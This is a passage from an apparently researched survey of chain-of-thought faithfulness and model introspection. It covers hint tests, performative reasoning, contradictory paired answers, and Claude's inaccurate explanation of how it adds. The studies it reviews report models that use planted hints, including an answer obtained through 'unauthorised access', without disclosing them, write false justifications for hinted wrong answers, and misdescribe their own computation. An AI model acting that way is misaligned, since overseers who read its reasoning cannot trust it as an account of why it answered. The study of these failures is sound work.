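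A figure of 70% is also little help in judging the next solution a user reads. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, make this objection to intervention tests in general. The tests measure how strongly reasoning and answers are connected across many cases, but they don't directly show whether one particular chain of thought is faithful.

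### Answers that form before the text states them

A model may settle on an answer early but keep writing as if it were still deciding. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, call this performative reasoning. They studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on two sets of four-option questions. The first set, a cleaned-up version of MMLU, mostly requires recall. The second, GPQA-Diamond, has 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps.

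Researchers tried to predict each model's final answer from the beginning of its reasoning in three ways. First, they trained a probe on a weighted combination of activations from different tokens, because simpler probes that read one token at a time performed near chance. Second, they stopped the model partway through its reasoning and forced it to choose an option. Third, they had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the text and either predict the answer or report that the text didn't yet indicate one.

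On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate almost from the first step, while the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured how differently the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose as the text grew, where 0 means they rose together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so its text lagged somewhat behind the probe even on the hard questions.

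In one example, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant. The probe assigned over 90% confidence to the final answer before the reasoning began, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. In another example, about the programming language Python, the probe first predicted an answer that was right for an older version of the language. Its prediction changed at about the point where the model mentioned the newer version.

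The probe shows only that the answer is readable from the activations. Forced answering also shows that the model can produce the answer at that point. Neither shows that the rest of the reasoning could not have changed the answer. Someone who is nearly sure of a sum may still check it and keep the same answer, but would have changed it if they had found a mistake. Orderly arguments also often end with their conclusion, so the monitor's delay isn't a fault in itself. The text is misleading only if it states or implies that the answer is still undecided.

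Expressions of doubt seem to carry some information. Boppana and colleagues found that the probe was at least 90% confident throughout 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 MMLU responses. Those responses contained 0.020 instances of backtracking, reconsidering or sudden realisation per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. But such remarks did not reliably come just before or just after a change in the probe's prediction. They tended to follow the change in some comparisons and precede it in others, and the results depended on how the researchers defined a change.

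Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared when a model commits to the correct answer with when that answer appears in its written reasoning. They tested nine open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven tests of maths, logic, planning and science. After each reasoning step, they passed the model's activations through its own output stage to measure the probability of the correct answer. They counted the model as committed if this probability exceeded 0.3, and checked whether the answer had appeared in the text yet.

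In a ten-step solution, for example, the probability might pass 0.3 at step 3 and the text might first give the answer at step 7. The two measures agree at steps 1 and 2, where there is neither commitment nor a written answer, and from step 7 on, where there are both. They disagree at steps 3 to 6, so alignment is 60%. Alignment averaged 61.9% across all the models and tests, ranging from 4.4% for one model on a planning test to 91.6% for another on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

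Li and colleagues sorted 168,302 mismatches into overlapping categories and classed 58.0% as "confabulated steps", at which the probability hardly changes while the text continues. The label refers only to this timing and doesn't imply that the step is false, as "confabulation" does when applied to people. Li and colleagues explicitly leave open whether such steps do something that their measure misses.

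These percentages measure early commitment only indirectly. The measure tracks the probability of the correct answer, so a model committed to a wrong answer counts as uncommitted. As described, the definition of a confabulated step would also cover the opposite mismatch, in which the text already contains the correct answer (perhaps in a list of options) but its probability stays low. A separate category, for models that settle on the answer at least two steps before the text states it, accounts for only 1.4%.

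The paper's interventions are better evidence. Replacing the text of confabulated steps with text from elsewhere changed accuracy by only 0.2 points, while replacing neighbouring or randomly chosen steps reduced it more. Cutting the reasoning off at a confabulated step also gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it off at a random one. That comparison is less clear, because confabulated steps may tend to come late, when the model has already written most of what it needs. Together, the results suggest that much of this text doesn't affect the final answer, at least when other text replaces it.

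### Text that helps whatever it says

A model may need to write text before answering without relying on the text's meaning. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Most of the models learned to write a record of A*, a standard search procedure that explores the most promising squares first, before giving the path. Each line records a square that the procedure is adding to its list or crossing off, and the estimated length of a path through that square. A program can check every line, which is impossible with ordinary prose.

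One model learned from 500,000 mazes with their correct paths and correct search records. A second learned from the same mazes and paths, but each maze was paired with the record from a different maze. A third learned only the paths. On new mazes of the same kind, the model trained only on paths found a valid path 10.0% of the time, compared with 79.9% for the model trained on correct records and 83.3% for the model trained on swapped records. When the model trained on swapped records found a correct path, the record it had written first was never a valid search of that maze.

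With another style of training maze, the model trained on swapped records did even better. On one unfamiliar kind of cave-like maze, it found 95.4% of the paths, compared with 62.1% for the model trained on correct records. Accuracy and the validity of the records also diverged after further training that rewarded correct paths. In one model trained on correct records, accuracy on familiar mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of the model's correct paths that came with a valid record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

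A cook might time a soft-boiled egg by singing a four-minute song. Another song of the same length would work as well, but if she sings nothing she may overcook the egg. The song's length matters even though its words have nothing to do with eggs. Inert text in a model's reasoning is different, because removing it wouldn't change the answer.

The maze records may work like the song, perhaps by giving the model more tokens in which to compute. But the main comparison is between models with different training, so it shows that learning to write records helps, not that a trained model relies on the record it has just written. Testing that would require deleting or exchanging the record just before the model gives its path. It is also unclear what in the swapped records helped. Accuracy fell when only a small share of the records were swapped, and rose again as the share approached 100%. Valmeekam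 and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than correctness.

They report largely consistent results after training Qwen3 8B, an existing language model, in the same three ways. Even so, a record of a search is a narrow kind of text. When Lanham's model read that 20% of television owners had four or more televisions and calculated 6%, it was plainly using the meaning of the sentence. The maze experiment shows that text can improve a model's answers even when the model doesn't use its meaning, so improvement alone is not evidence that a model follows the steps it writes.

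### Shared concepts and their effects

Another approach is to examine a model's activations to see whether it uses the same information with and without written reasoning. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for five open models of up to 9 billion parameters, on school maths, science and logic questions. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activations with a few active features out of many thousands. Each feature tends to respond to one theme, such as Chinese place names or the style of exam questions, and the researchers treat it as a concept.

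They recorded which features were active when a model answered directly and when it answered after reasoning. Then they deleted the features common to both from the direct run and measured the effect:

Δp = probability of the answer before deletion − probability after deletion

Deleting the shared features lowered the probability considerably, nearly as much as deleting the same number of the most strongly active features. Deleting the same number of unshared features barely changed it. So the shared concepts help produce the answer.

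However, greater overlap between the two runs hardly predicted a greater effect. Of every 100 cases with above-median overlap, about 54 also had an above-median Δp, compared with the 50 expected if the two were unrelated. Overlap counts everything the runs share, including the topic, the language and the format of the question, so runs can overlap more while sharing less of what determines the answer. Suppose the runs for one question share 90 features, nearly all about the topic, and deleting them lowers the probability of the answer from 0.8 to 0.7. The runs for another question share only 40, but these include the few that favour option B over option C, and deleting them lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.2.

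Wang and colleagues interpret a large Δp as evidence of faithful reasoning, which seems too strong because the direct run contains no reasoning text. The question could activate the same features in both runs, and those features could produce the answer even if the written steps had no effect. Deleting the features from the run with reasoning had a similarly large effect, but this doesn't show whether they came from the steps or from the question. The study also includes only cases where both runs gave the same answer, to avoid confusing faithfulness with the benefits of reasoning. This excludes every case where the reasoning changed the answer, and in those cases it would be easiest to show that the text mattered.

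### Why difficulty matters

Most people can double a recipe in their heads, but to adapt one for 4 people to serve 37, they would probably write down the intermediate amounts. A language model has a similar limit. Its fixed number of layers limits how many successive calculations it can do before it must produce a token. If a problem needs more than that, the model has to write down an intermediate result and continue from there. If it can solve the problem in one pass, the written reasoning contributes less to the answer.

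Lanham and colleagues asked models of various sizes to add between 2 and 16 numbers, with and without written reasoning. Larger models more often gave the same answer both ways, as did models of a given size when the sum was easier. On seven of eight multiple-choice tests, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than a 175-billion-parameter model's. Even smaller models gained little or nothing from reasoning, presumably because they could not yet use it well, so it mattered most to models of intermediate ability.

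Boppana and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. On MMLU, the probe could predict the full-sized model's answer almost immediately. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. The same questions were harder for the smaller model, so difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. A newer model may solve a problem in one pass that an older one had to work through in writing, in which case results from the older model would overstate how much the newer one depends on its written reasoning.

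Li and colleagues report a result that seems to conflict with this finding. Alignment between commitment and text was lowest where reasoning improved accuracy most (r = −0.42 across 35 combinations of model and test). But the correlation depends heavily on one planning test, and a rank-based version was not statistically significant. The two findings are also compatible, since a model might need its first few written steps to reach the answer and then write many more that it doesn't need.

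Even if a model needs to write text to reach an answer, the text may not describe the calculation. Models that had learned only the paths solved a tenth of the mazes. Another model solved 83.3%, but the search records it wrote did not fit the maze it was solving.

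## Whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced it

A model can follow its written steps to an answer and still leave out what made it write those steps. Suppose a user asks which planet has the shortest day and adds that her teacher says it is Mars. The model writes that small planets spin faster and answers Mars. Editing the claim about small planets might well change the answer. But if the model would have answered Jupiter without the remark about the teacher, its written reasoning omits a cause, just as the shoppers' explanations omitted the position of the stockings.

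### The hint test

Researchers look for such omissions with a hint test:

1. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again, adding a hint that points to a different option.
3. They keep only the cases in which the answer moves to the hinted option.
4. They check whether the reasoning in those cases says that the hint played a part.

The disclosure rate is the share of cases that pass the last check. Nisbett and Wilson could only estimate how many of the students who answered "Tide" had needed the cue. Researchers can ask a model the same question with and without the hint, so they have much better evidence about individual answers. But the test covers only the hint, and reasoning that mentions it may leave out other causes.

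The test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023). In one version, described by Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option this pattern favoured, but their reasoning never mentioned the pattern. When the favoured option was wrong, the models still wrote detailed arguments for it.

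Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes the test on two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. One hint was a statement that a Stanford professor favoured an option. Another was the answer itself, placed in invented "metadata" attached to the question. A third was a message that told the model it had gained unauthorised access to the system, gave it the answer and left it to decide whether to use that answer. On average across all types of hint, Claude disclosed the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. For the group of hints that included the unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for DeepSeek-R1.

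Reasoning that omitted the hint was on average substantially longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. The models also tended to mention the hint less often on harder questions. Anthropic nevertheless suggests that models might be unable to hide their real reasons on tasks hard enough to require written reasoning. This suggestion is compatible with the results, because choosing the hinted option is easy however hard the question is. A fairer test of it would use a hint that takes several steps to exploit.

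### Correcting for answers that change by chance

A model sometimes gives different answers to the same question, so some answers change to the hinted option by chance. The hint did not cause those changes, so counting them as failures to disclose its influence makes the disclosure rate too low.

The standard correction assumes that chance switches spread evenly over the options. Let p be the share of questions on which the model switches to the hinted option, q the share on which it switches to any other option, and n the number of options. Leaving out the original answer and the hinted one, n − 2 options remain. Each attracts q/(n − 2) of the switches on average, so chance should send about as many to the hinted option. The share of hinted switches that the hint actually caused is then

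1 − q / ((n − 2) × p)

and dividing the raw disclosure rate by this share gives the corrected rate. Suppose there are four options, p is 0.30, q is 0.12 and the raw rate is 0.20. In 100 questions, the model switches to the hinted option 30 times and mentions the hint in 6 of them. Chance accounts for about 6 of the 30 switches, which leaves 24, so the corrected rate is 6/24, or 0.25.

The assumption fails when the hint is correct. Researchers can give a correct hint only on a question that the model first got wrong, and a model that tries again is more likely to choose the right answer than any particular wrong one. Suppose that on 100 such questions, the model switches to the right answer on 30 and to another wrong answer on 4. It would have found 15 of the 30 right answers without the hint, and it mentions the hint in 12 of the other 15. The true disclosure rate is 12/15, or 80%. The formula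 attributes only 2 of the 30 switches to chance and gives 12/28, or 43%.

Models seem to disclose wrong hints more readily than right ones. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises a study in which Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Newer models from several developers still follow planted hints, though they follow wrong ones less often. When they do follow a wrong hint, they are more likely to mention it than when they follow a right one. This gap in disclosure narrows but remains when researchers discard questions that a model can get right by itself on another try. One plausible reason is that a model can usually find a good argument for a right answer but may have little besides the hint to support a wrong one.

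### More models, and two ways of judging them

Young ran the hint test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. Written hints moved the answer to the hinted option in 10,276 cases. The main judge, another language model, found that the reasoning disclosed the hint in 69.7% of these. Rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size was a poor predictor of its rate.

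Young's main judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method searched for telltale phrases, such as "the professor said", counted any match as disclosure, and passed only the remaining cases to a panel of three other models.

| What the hint tells the model | Disclosure according to the main judge | Disclosure according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
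| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this letter | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but in almost half of the cases the main judge did not classify their reasoning as relying on the professor's opinion. A model might write that a professor favours B, argue for B on other grounds and conclude that the professor was right. Someone checking for outside influence would still notice the professor, but the reasoning would mislead anyone who wanted to know why the model chose B.

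The ranking of the models differs between the two methods, although Young says it is stable. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh under the main judge, with 68.3%, and first under the second method, with 98.9%. OLMo-3.1-32B-Think drops from third to ninth.

The results also do not show that models have become more likely to disclose hints since Anthropic's experiment. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed 74.8% of the hints in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of disclosure and possible changes to the model. Young also did not correct the rates for chance switches.

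A simple keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking but in only about 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it when they answer. The keyword counts can't establish that, because final answers are short and leave out most of the thinking, whatever it is about. A better comparison would count how often other reasoning steps appear in the answer. Still, anyone who reads only the answer will miss most of these acknowledgements. Many developers now show only a summary of a model's reasoning, so outsiders often can't tell whether the reasoning mentioned a hint that the summary leaves out.

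Anthropic also tried to raise disclosure by training Claude with rewards for correct answers to hard maths and coding problems. It expected that a model that relied more on its reasoning would reveal more in it. The disclosure rate rose at first, by 63% of its starting value on one set of questions and 41% on another, but levelled off at 28% on the first set and 20% on the second.

In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose these answers in over 99% of cases, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often wrote a false justification for the wrong answer instead. This kind of training rewards only the answer, so it doesn't particularly encourage a model to mention the hint.

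### Working backwards from a suggested answer

A hint can also change the steps in the written reasoning. Suppose a model must work out how many bottles are left when 8 crates hold 15 bottles each and 6 bottles break. The answer is 114, but the user suggests 110. The model writes that 8 × 15 is 116, subtracts 6 and gets 110. If the user suggests 120, the model writes that 8 × 15 is 126. The reasoning presents the total as a result of the product, but the suggested total determined the product.

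The text interventions described in the previous section could miss this. If an experimenter changed the written 116 to 130, the model might well then answer 124, which would show that the answer depends on the text. To find out where the 116 came from, the experimenter has to vary the suggestion and see whether the product changes with it.

*CRoS* (2026), a paper on a training method of that name, has a similar example. Two models, one trained with the new method and one with an older method, had to give the probability of exactly two heads in six fair coin flips. Exactly two heads occur in 15 of the 64 equally likely sequences, so the probability is 15/64, or 0.234375. Metadata attached to the question hinted at a wrong answer, 0.24609375. Both models answered correctly without the hint and switched to the wrong figure with it. Their responses include the line "Let's recalculate to match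 the expected answer" and a remark that the figure in the metadata might differ slightly because of rounding. Rounding cannot explain the difference, since 0.234375 is exact. A response can therefore mention the hint and still misstate how it relates to the answer.

Starting from a conclusion isn't misleading in itself. A model could write that it is checking the suggested 110 and then reject it when it doesn't fit, or it could accept the suggestion and say so.

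*Thought Branches* (2025) distinguishes a hint that produces plainly illogical reasoning from one that adds a slight bias which builds up over many sentences. The hint might also act only early, when the model frames the question, or only late, when it weighs the evidence. To tell these possibilities apart, the paper restarts the model from different points in its reasoning and compares the distribution of its answers at each point. A careful reader has a chance of finding the fault if the answers jump towards the hinted option after one sentence, but if they drift there gradually, each sentence may look reasonable.

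### Contradictory answers without a planted hint

Critics can object that questions don't normally contain an answer key. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, by Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, tests for undisclosed influences without planting any. The researchers asked models whether X is larger than Y and, separately, whether Y is larger than X. They removed pairs in which the same answer to both questions could be right, so a model that answers No to both contradicts itself.

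In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, it reasoned that a place in the northern hemisphere can't be south of one in the southern hemisphere, and answered No. It gave this correct answer 198 times out of 200. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered No 126 times out of 200. In one of those wrong responses, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Either argument might seem reasonable alone, but a model that applied the same standard to each question would not use both.

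Arcuschin and colleagues collected ten responses to each question in 4,834 pairs. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards Yes or No across the whole group of similar questions, and the pair's errors went in that direction. A model that guesses at random will rarely meet all three conditions.

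GPT-4o-mini did worst, with 13.49% of pairs, and most newer models did much better. The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget. With the largest budget, Claude's rate rose slightly. On some questions it had previously declined to answer for lack of information, it now invented reasons for a Yes or a No.

Claude's 0.04% and its 25% disclosure rate measure different things. The disclosure rate is how often the model's reasoning mentioned a planted hint, counting only cases in which the hint had swayed the model. The 0.04% is how often the paired questions revealed a strong bias of one particular kind. A model could rarely have such a bias and still never mention it, so the lower figure doesn't show that planted hints exaggerate the problem.

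Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the contradictions might instead arise because rewording a question changes which facts the model recalls. If it recalls one release date for a film when the film comes first in the question and another when it comes second, its reasoning may accurately report what it recalled. They reply that the altered facts systematically favour the same answer, and that probes can partly detect the bias in the model's activations before the reasoning begins. However, the probes show only that the information is present. The river example is harder to explain by recall, because the model stated the same locations both times and changed the argument. One could test the recall explanation more directly by including the relevant facts in both questions and checking whether the contradictions persist.

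They also found models that reached the right answer to hard maths problems through a plainly invalid step. The written reasoning did not mention that the step was invalid, but the models classified it as illogical when asked about it separately. In those cases the written proof cannot have justified the answer, but this does not show how the models reached it.

### Whether leaving out a cause makes reasoning unfaithful

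Barez and colleagues call reasoning that omits a decisive hint unfaithful, while Zaman and Srivastava object that it may only be incomplete. Zaman and Srivastava accept that the hint test usefully measures whether a model reports an influence that researchers know about. But the test does not distinguish incomplete reasoning from invented reasoning.

They first reproduced the usual result with three small models. When a model changed its answer to the hinted one, its reasoning failed to disclose the hint in at least 80% of cases, and in nearly all cases where the hint was metadata or a pattern of black squares marking the answer. They then applied other measures to the reasoning texts that had not disclosed the hint.

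One measure was their test from the previous section, which replaces the whole text with "...". In many settings, more than 20% of the failed texts passed this test because the answer changed, and in one setting 60% did. Another measure retrains the model to "unlearn" a single step of its reasoning, then has it answer the question again without any written reasoning. If unlearning any one step changes the answer, the whole text passes. For one model, on every set of questions and with every hint, at least half of the texts that this measure could assess passed.

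These results show that much of the reasoning affects the answer, but they do not show that the reasoning is true. If a hint leads a model to write a bad argument for B, and deleting the argument makes the model stop answering B, the argument passes the first measure even if every statement in it is false. The second measure is easier to pass, because one relevant step is enough.

Zaman and Srivastava's next argument is that models disclose more when they get more attempts. They collected 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses would mention the hint. With n responses that moved to the hinted answer, of which c mention the hint, the estimate is

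1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses out of n. For the professor hint, one model approached 90% at k = 16, while the other two small models stayed below 50%. For metadata and black squares, extra attempts made little difference in any of the three. They conclude that models often leave the professor out for lack of room, and that the omissions for the other hints are more likely to be genuine unfaithfulness.

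The measure rises with k, the number of attempts, if the model ever mentions the hint. If 2 of 20 responses mention it, the estimate is 10% for one attempt and 76% for ten. But a user normally reads only one response, which has a 10% chance of mentioning the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava anticipate the objection that they are picking out lucky runs. They reply that if disclosure were a matter of luck, it would grow in a similar way for every kind of hint as more responses are sampled. The difference between the hints is real, but different rates of random disclosure would be enough to produce it. A model that mentions the professor at random in 10% of its responses has an 81% chance of doing so at least once in 16 responses. If it mentions metadata in 0.2% of its responses, the chance is only 3%, and the curve looks flat.

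The judge used to detect mentions of the hint was also inaccurate. When Zaman and Srivastava checked it against their own labels, only 36% of the disclosures it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. They repeated the deletion and unlearning tests using only texts that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held. That check does not cover the results for repeated attempts, where one false alarm among 16 responses is enough to count as disclosure.

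Their last experiment is the most convincing. It separates the effect that a hint has directly on the answer from the effect that it has by changing the text, using only reasoning that does not mention the hint. In an invented example, the probability that a model chooses the hinted option might be:

| Question | Reasoning | Probability of the hinted option |
|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | Written without the hint | 0.10 |
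| With the hint | Written without the hint | 0.25 |
| Without the hint | Written with the hint | 0.45 |

Adding the hint while keeping the old reasoning raises the probability by 0.15, which is the direct effect. Using the reasoning the model wrote under the hint, but without the hint, raises it by 0.35, which is the effect through the text. For the professor hint, the three small models all showed an effect through the text on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was generally larger for metadata, which gives the answer away, and the effect through the text was generally larger for black squares. Results for larger models were more mixed. For Qwen-3-32B with metadata, the reasoning written under the hint made the hinted answer less likely.

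Reasoning that never mentions a hint can still carry the hint's influence to the answer, so such reasoning isn't always a justification added afterwards. But this makes the omission more troubling for a reader, because the hint has shaped an argument that helps produce the answer, and that argument reads as if it came from the question alone.

The cases that Barez and colleagues collect show that a model's reasoning is not a reliable list of what influenced the model. Zaman and Srivastava's experiments do not change that, but they show that even when the reasoning leaves out a hint, the stated steps may still have played a part. Zaman and Srivastava say explicitly that they do not claim all chains of thought are faithful.

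Researchers have to test the reasons a particular text gives to find out whether it is false or only incomplete. In the planet example, an experimenter could keep the teacher's remark but change the model's sentence to say that large planets spin faster. If the model still answers Mars without correcting the sentence, that is evidence that its stated reason did not decide the answer. If it switches to Jupiter, the sentence helped produce the answer, and the model's account is incomplete because it doesn't mention that the teacher's remark led the model to write that sentence.

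## Whether a model can report how it reached an answer

To test a post hoc report, researchers need separate evidence of how the model reached its answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) presents such evidence for how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59.

### How one model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey's team built a second network that approximates Claude's activations using millions of features, including some for numbers ending in 9. They then traced which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. For 36 + 59 they found two main paths, which run in parallel:

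- On the approximate path, features for numbers of roughly the right size activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60. This activates a feature for sums near 92.
- On the last-digit path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, like an entry in a memorised table. This activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

Neither path produces 95 by itself. But if the approximate path narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers, such as 88 to 97, only 95 ends in 5.

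A person adding 36 + 59 in columns gets 8 tens from the 3 and the 5, and carries another ten from 6 + 9. The model's approximate path estimates the whole sum, so its estimate already includes that ten and nothing needs carrying.

Because the tracing describes an approximation of Claude, the team also intervened on Claude itself. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, Claude answered 98, which is about the right size but ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91 rather than the 92 expected from 6 + 6, so the two paths don't explain everything. Claude also used the feature for adding 6 and 9 to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of a journal, apparently by adding 36 to 1959. Replacing it with the feature for adding two 9s changed the year from 1995 to 1998.

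When asked to explain briefly how it got 95, Claude replied that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1" and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues also traced the answer in this conversation and found the same features as before, so Claude had not switched to the method it described.

The reply is right that Claude combines the 6 with the 9, and that this settles the last digit. It is false about the carrying, which did not appear in the trace. The method might have missed a carrying step, since it gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts the team has tried, and even then captures a small fraction of the mechanisms. But a hidden carrying step would at most work alongside the two paths, so the reply would still be incomplete because it doesn't mention an estimate.

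In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the process differently for three mid-sized models. They find that these models represent numbers as points on a generalised helix, and propose that the models add using a "Clock" algorithm, which is roughly like turning a clock hand. On a ten-hour dial, for example, nine hours after 6 is 5. The two studies examined different models with different tools, so both descriptions could be right, though neither resembles the method children learn at school.

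### Where the story of carrying probably comes from

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to add and learned to explain addition separately. Its training text contains many explanations written by people, and a model that learns to predict such text will learn that "carried the 1" is a likely reply to a question about a sum. Training also adjusted Claude's connections so that it gave correct sums, whatever method that produced, but nothing in this process required its explanations to match the method.

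Nisbett and Wilson theorised that people explain their own behaviour using common knowledge about why people act. Claude similarly seems to explain how it adds using common knowledge about how people add, which is even less likely to describe what Claude does.

The suggestion is plausible, and researchers could test it by training a model on text in which people always explain addition by rounding, such as working out 36 + 59 as 36 + 60 − 1. If the model then described rounding while still using the same two paths to produce its answers, this would show that its explanations come from the text.

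The question put to Claude was also ambiguous, because "How did you get that?" can be a request for a justification. A parent who remembers that 7 × 8 is 56 may tell a child that it is 7 × 7 plus another 7, without claiming to have worked it out that way. One false reply therefore doesn't show that Claude can't report anything about its own processing.

### What a model knows that an onlooker does not

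Philosophers say that people have privileged access to some of their mental states. For example, you know that you are hungry without observing yourself, while other people have to infer it from your face or what you say (*In-Context Neurofeedback*, 2026). A model has privileged access to something if its report depends on internal states that an outside observer can't use. Researchers can test this with an observer control, as Nisbett and Wilson did with people.

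Some apparent successes fail this test. Comsa and Shanahan (2025) reported that a model, after writing a sentence, could identify its own *temperature*, the setting that determines how randomly it picks each token. *In-Context Neurofeedback* describes how Song and colleagues (2025) then showed that the model's answer followed the style of the sentence rather than the actual setting, so anyone who read the sentence could have made the same guess.

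Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical, and compared the replies with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, a model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. Grammar may be a poor test of whether a model has special access to its own probabilities, though, because models trained on similar text are likely to assign similar probabilities.

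*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) summarises a more positive result from Binder and colleagues (2024), who trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. A model predicted its own behaviour better than another model that had learned from the same information about it, so something inside the first model evidently helped.

But the model might have been simulating itself, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge. If someone asks whether you would laugh at a certain joke, you can imagine hearing it and notice whether you want to laugh. You will probably be right, even if you have no idea what makes jokes funny to you. Similarly, Claude could correctly predict that it would answer 95 without any information about the two paths.

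In 2025, Plunkett and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the human study of stated and fitted weights. They trained models to sort items using a randomly generated weight for each feature, then asked the models how much each feature mattered. The reports were accurate. Because the weights were random, the models could not have derived them from a shared theory about what usually matters, which is an advantage over the studies of homes and movies. But Plunkett and colleagues note that the models may have stored the weights as facts about themselves during training, and repeated those facts without using the process that did the sorting. Researchers could test this by altering the activations so that one feature temporarily counts for more, then checking whether its reported weight also rises.

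Singh and colleagues re-examined two experiments that their designers took as evidence of introspection. In the first, Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences about good and bad behaviour into two groups, using a number computed from a model's activations. They showed the model some sentences with their group labels and asked it to label new ones, which it did much better than chance. Singh and colleagues then gave a simple classifier only the initial representations of the words, before the model had processed them. The classifier did at least as well as the model. When Singh and colleagues used groups that no longer followed the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would reach by always naming the more common group.

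In the second experiment, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues measured how strongly a model's own knowledge (the capital of France is Paris) competed with a false claim in the prompt (it is Rome). They then asked the model to classify the outcome into one of three categories. On one version of the measure, Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time, while a classifier that saw only the initial representations of words such as "France" and "Rome" was right 50% of the time.

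These controls show that a model can do both tasks without privileged access. The models may still have had such access, because a model could have drawn an answer from its own activations even if that answer was also available from the text.

### Planting a concept in the network

A more direct approach is to change a model's internal state and see whether its report changes too. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with a technique he calls concept injection:

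1. He recorded a model's activations for "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. The result is a list of numbers, or vector, that stands for bread.
2. He told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its network, and asked whether it noticed one.
3. In some trials, he added the vector to the model's activations while it responded. In control trials, he added nothing.
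4. He counted a coherent response as a success if the model said that it noticed a thought, identified the concept correctly, and reported noticing it before using the word.

The last condition excludes cases in which the model might have relied on reading its own output. A model that has just written "bread" for no apparent reason could infer from the text that something is wrong, as any other reader could.

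Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the most effective layer and strength. It never claimed to notice a thought in 100 control trials. Many failures were simple denials. In one failure, after Lindsey had injected "ocean", the model denied noticing anything but added that the ocean remained calm. In another, it said that its mental state felt like its "typical amphitheaters", broke off, and then reported a thought about amphitheatres.

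The successes show that a model's report can depend on its internal state without the model inferring that state from its own text. But they verify little of what the model says. Lindsey points out that a model may confabulate descriptions such as "overly intense" even when it has correctly detected and named the concept. Injection also puts a model in a state that it would not normally reach. And noticing one injected concept is much simpler than describing how two paths combine to produce a sum.

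Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to asking a model about its own actions. He inserted an unsuitable word, such as "bread", into Claude's side of a conversation and then asked Claude about it. Claude usually said the word was an accident. If he also injected the vector for bread into Claude's activations from before the word, Claude tended to accept the word as intended. So Claude was apparently checking the word against its earlier activations.

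Most people in the choice blindness experiment accepted a photograph they had not chosen. Claude was better at noticing a substituted word, but Lindsey could make it claim the word as its own by changing its earlier activations.

### Whether injection just makes the model say yes

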